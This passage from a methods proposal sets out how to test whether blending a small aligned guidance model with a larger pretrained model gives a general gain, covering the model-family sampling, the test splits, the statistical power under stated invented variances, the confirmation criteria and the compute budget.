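Another option is to hold quality constant and compare how much compute each method uses. Madhow and colleagues report that their sampling method matched best-of-N on a diffusion language model with 20% to 40% fewer queries to the pretrained model, though this count excludes the one-time training of their estimators. A blending study could similarly report how many answers the guidance model needs to match the blend, which would be easy to interpret.

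### A concrete design

The researchers would list every model family that meets fixed criteria, for example open weights, a small aligned model, and a larger pretrained model with an aligned counterpart. They would randomly draw three families for development and eight for the final test, and publish the list before running any experiments. Using eleven families is feasible, since Da Silva and colleagues' re-test of other techniques covered 14. Ideally, some of the eight test families would be released only after the method's settings were final.

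Two tasks would serve for development and six others for testing. The six should differ in kind, for example science questions, factual questions, logic puzzles, coding, instructions with checkable constraints, and safety. The safety task needs both harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, with separate scores. After tuning on the nine development pairs, the researchers would fix the settings and run four tests with 500 fresh prompts per task:

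| Test | What is new | Pairs | Tasks | Replies per blending method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Prompts only | 9 | 2 | 9,000 |
| New tasks | Prompts and tasks | 9 | 6 | 27,000 |
| New pairs | Prompts and models, from the development families | 9 | 2 | 9,000 |
| New families | Prompts, tasks, models and families | 24 | 6 | 72,000 |

In the test on new families, each of eight guidance models would guide three targets, one from its own family and two from others, and each target would have three guides. With the invented variances above, the standard error of the average gain on one task would be 1.84 points. Testing all 64 possible pairs would reduce it only to 1.79, and keeping the 24 pairs but using 1,950 prompts instead of 500 would reduce it only to 1.82. If the budget allows more runs, they should go to additional families.

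The report should give the gain or loss for every pair and task. Some apparent losses will be noise. If the true gain were exactly 2 points in all 144 combinations of the new-families test, with 10% disagreement, about 11 would still show a loss. If there were no true differences, three or four combinations would show statistically significant losses. The model of guidance, target and task effects can steady each estimate by using results from related combinations.

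### What would confirm or refute a general gain

The researchers also need to decide in advance what gain would be worth having, such as 2 points. The main result would be the average gain on new families and tasks, measured separately against each single-model baseline. The method should beat every baseline, because a user could choose any of them instead. This requirement needs no correction for multiple tests, because each extra baseline only makes success harder.

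A study would confirm a general gain if the 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 2 points for every baseline and the prediction interval for a new pair stayed above zero. If the confidence interval meets this standard but the prediction interval includes substantial losses, the method works on average, but users still have to test their own pair. If the researchers then found a warning sign that predicts the losses, such as a high intervention rate, they would need to test this new claim on further pairs.

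A confidence interval entirely below 2 points against any of these baselines would refute the claim. An interval that includes 2 points would leave the question open, so researchers shouldn't report it as evidence that the method fails.

With the invented variances, the confidence interval for a single task would be about ±4 points, so this design could confirm a large general gain but couldn't distinguish a 2-point gain from zero. Reliably detecting a 2-point average gain would take more than 50 guidance models and as many targets. The design should be more precise for comparing two similar methods, such as BlendIn and Nudging, because the difference between them probably varies less from pair to pair. If the standard deviations of that difference for guidance models, targets and their interaction were each 1 point, the interval would be only about ±1.3 points.

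The computation is feasible. Gan and colleagues report that 100 prompts take about five minutes, or three seconds each, with target models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. At that speed, the four tests would take about 195 hours for two blending methods and at most 130 hours for the other baselines, and tuning would take about 18 hours. The total is roughly 350 hours on their hardware, or about 3,000 with target models of 70 billion parameters. For comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues' re-test of min-p sampling used about 6,000 GPU-hours. Someone would also have to check the scoring, which would take about 27 hours if they read 200 replies from each of the eight tasks at a minute per reply.
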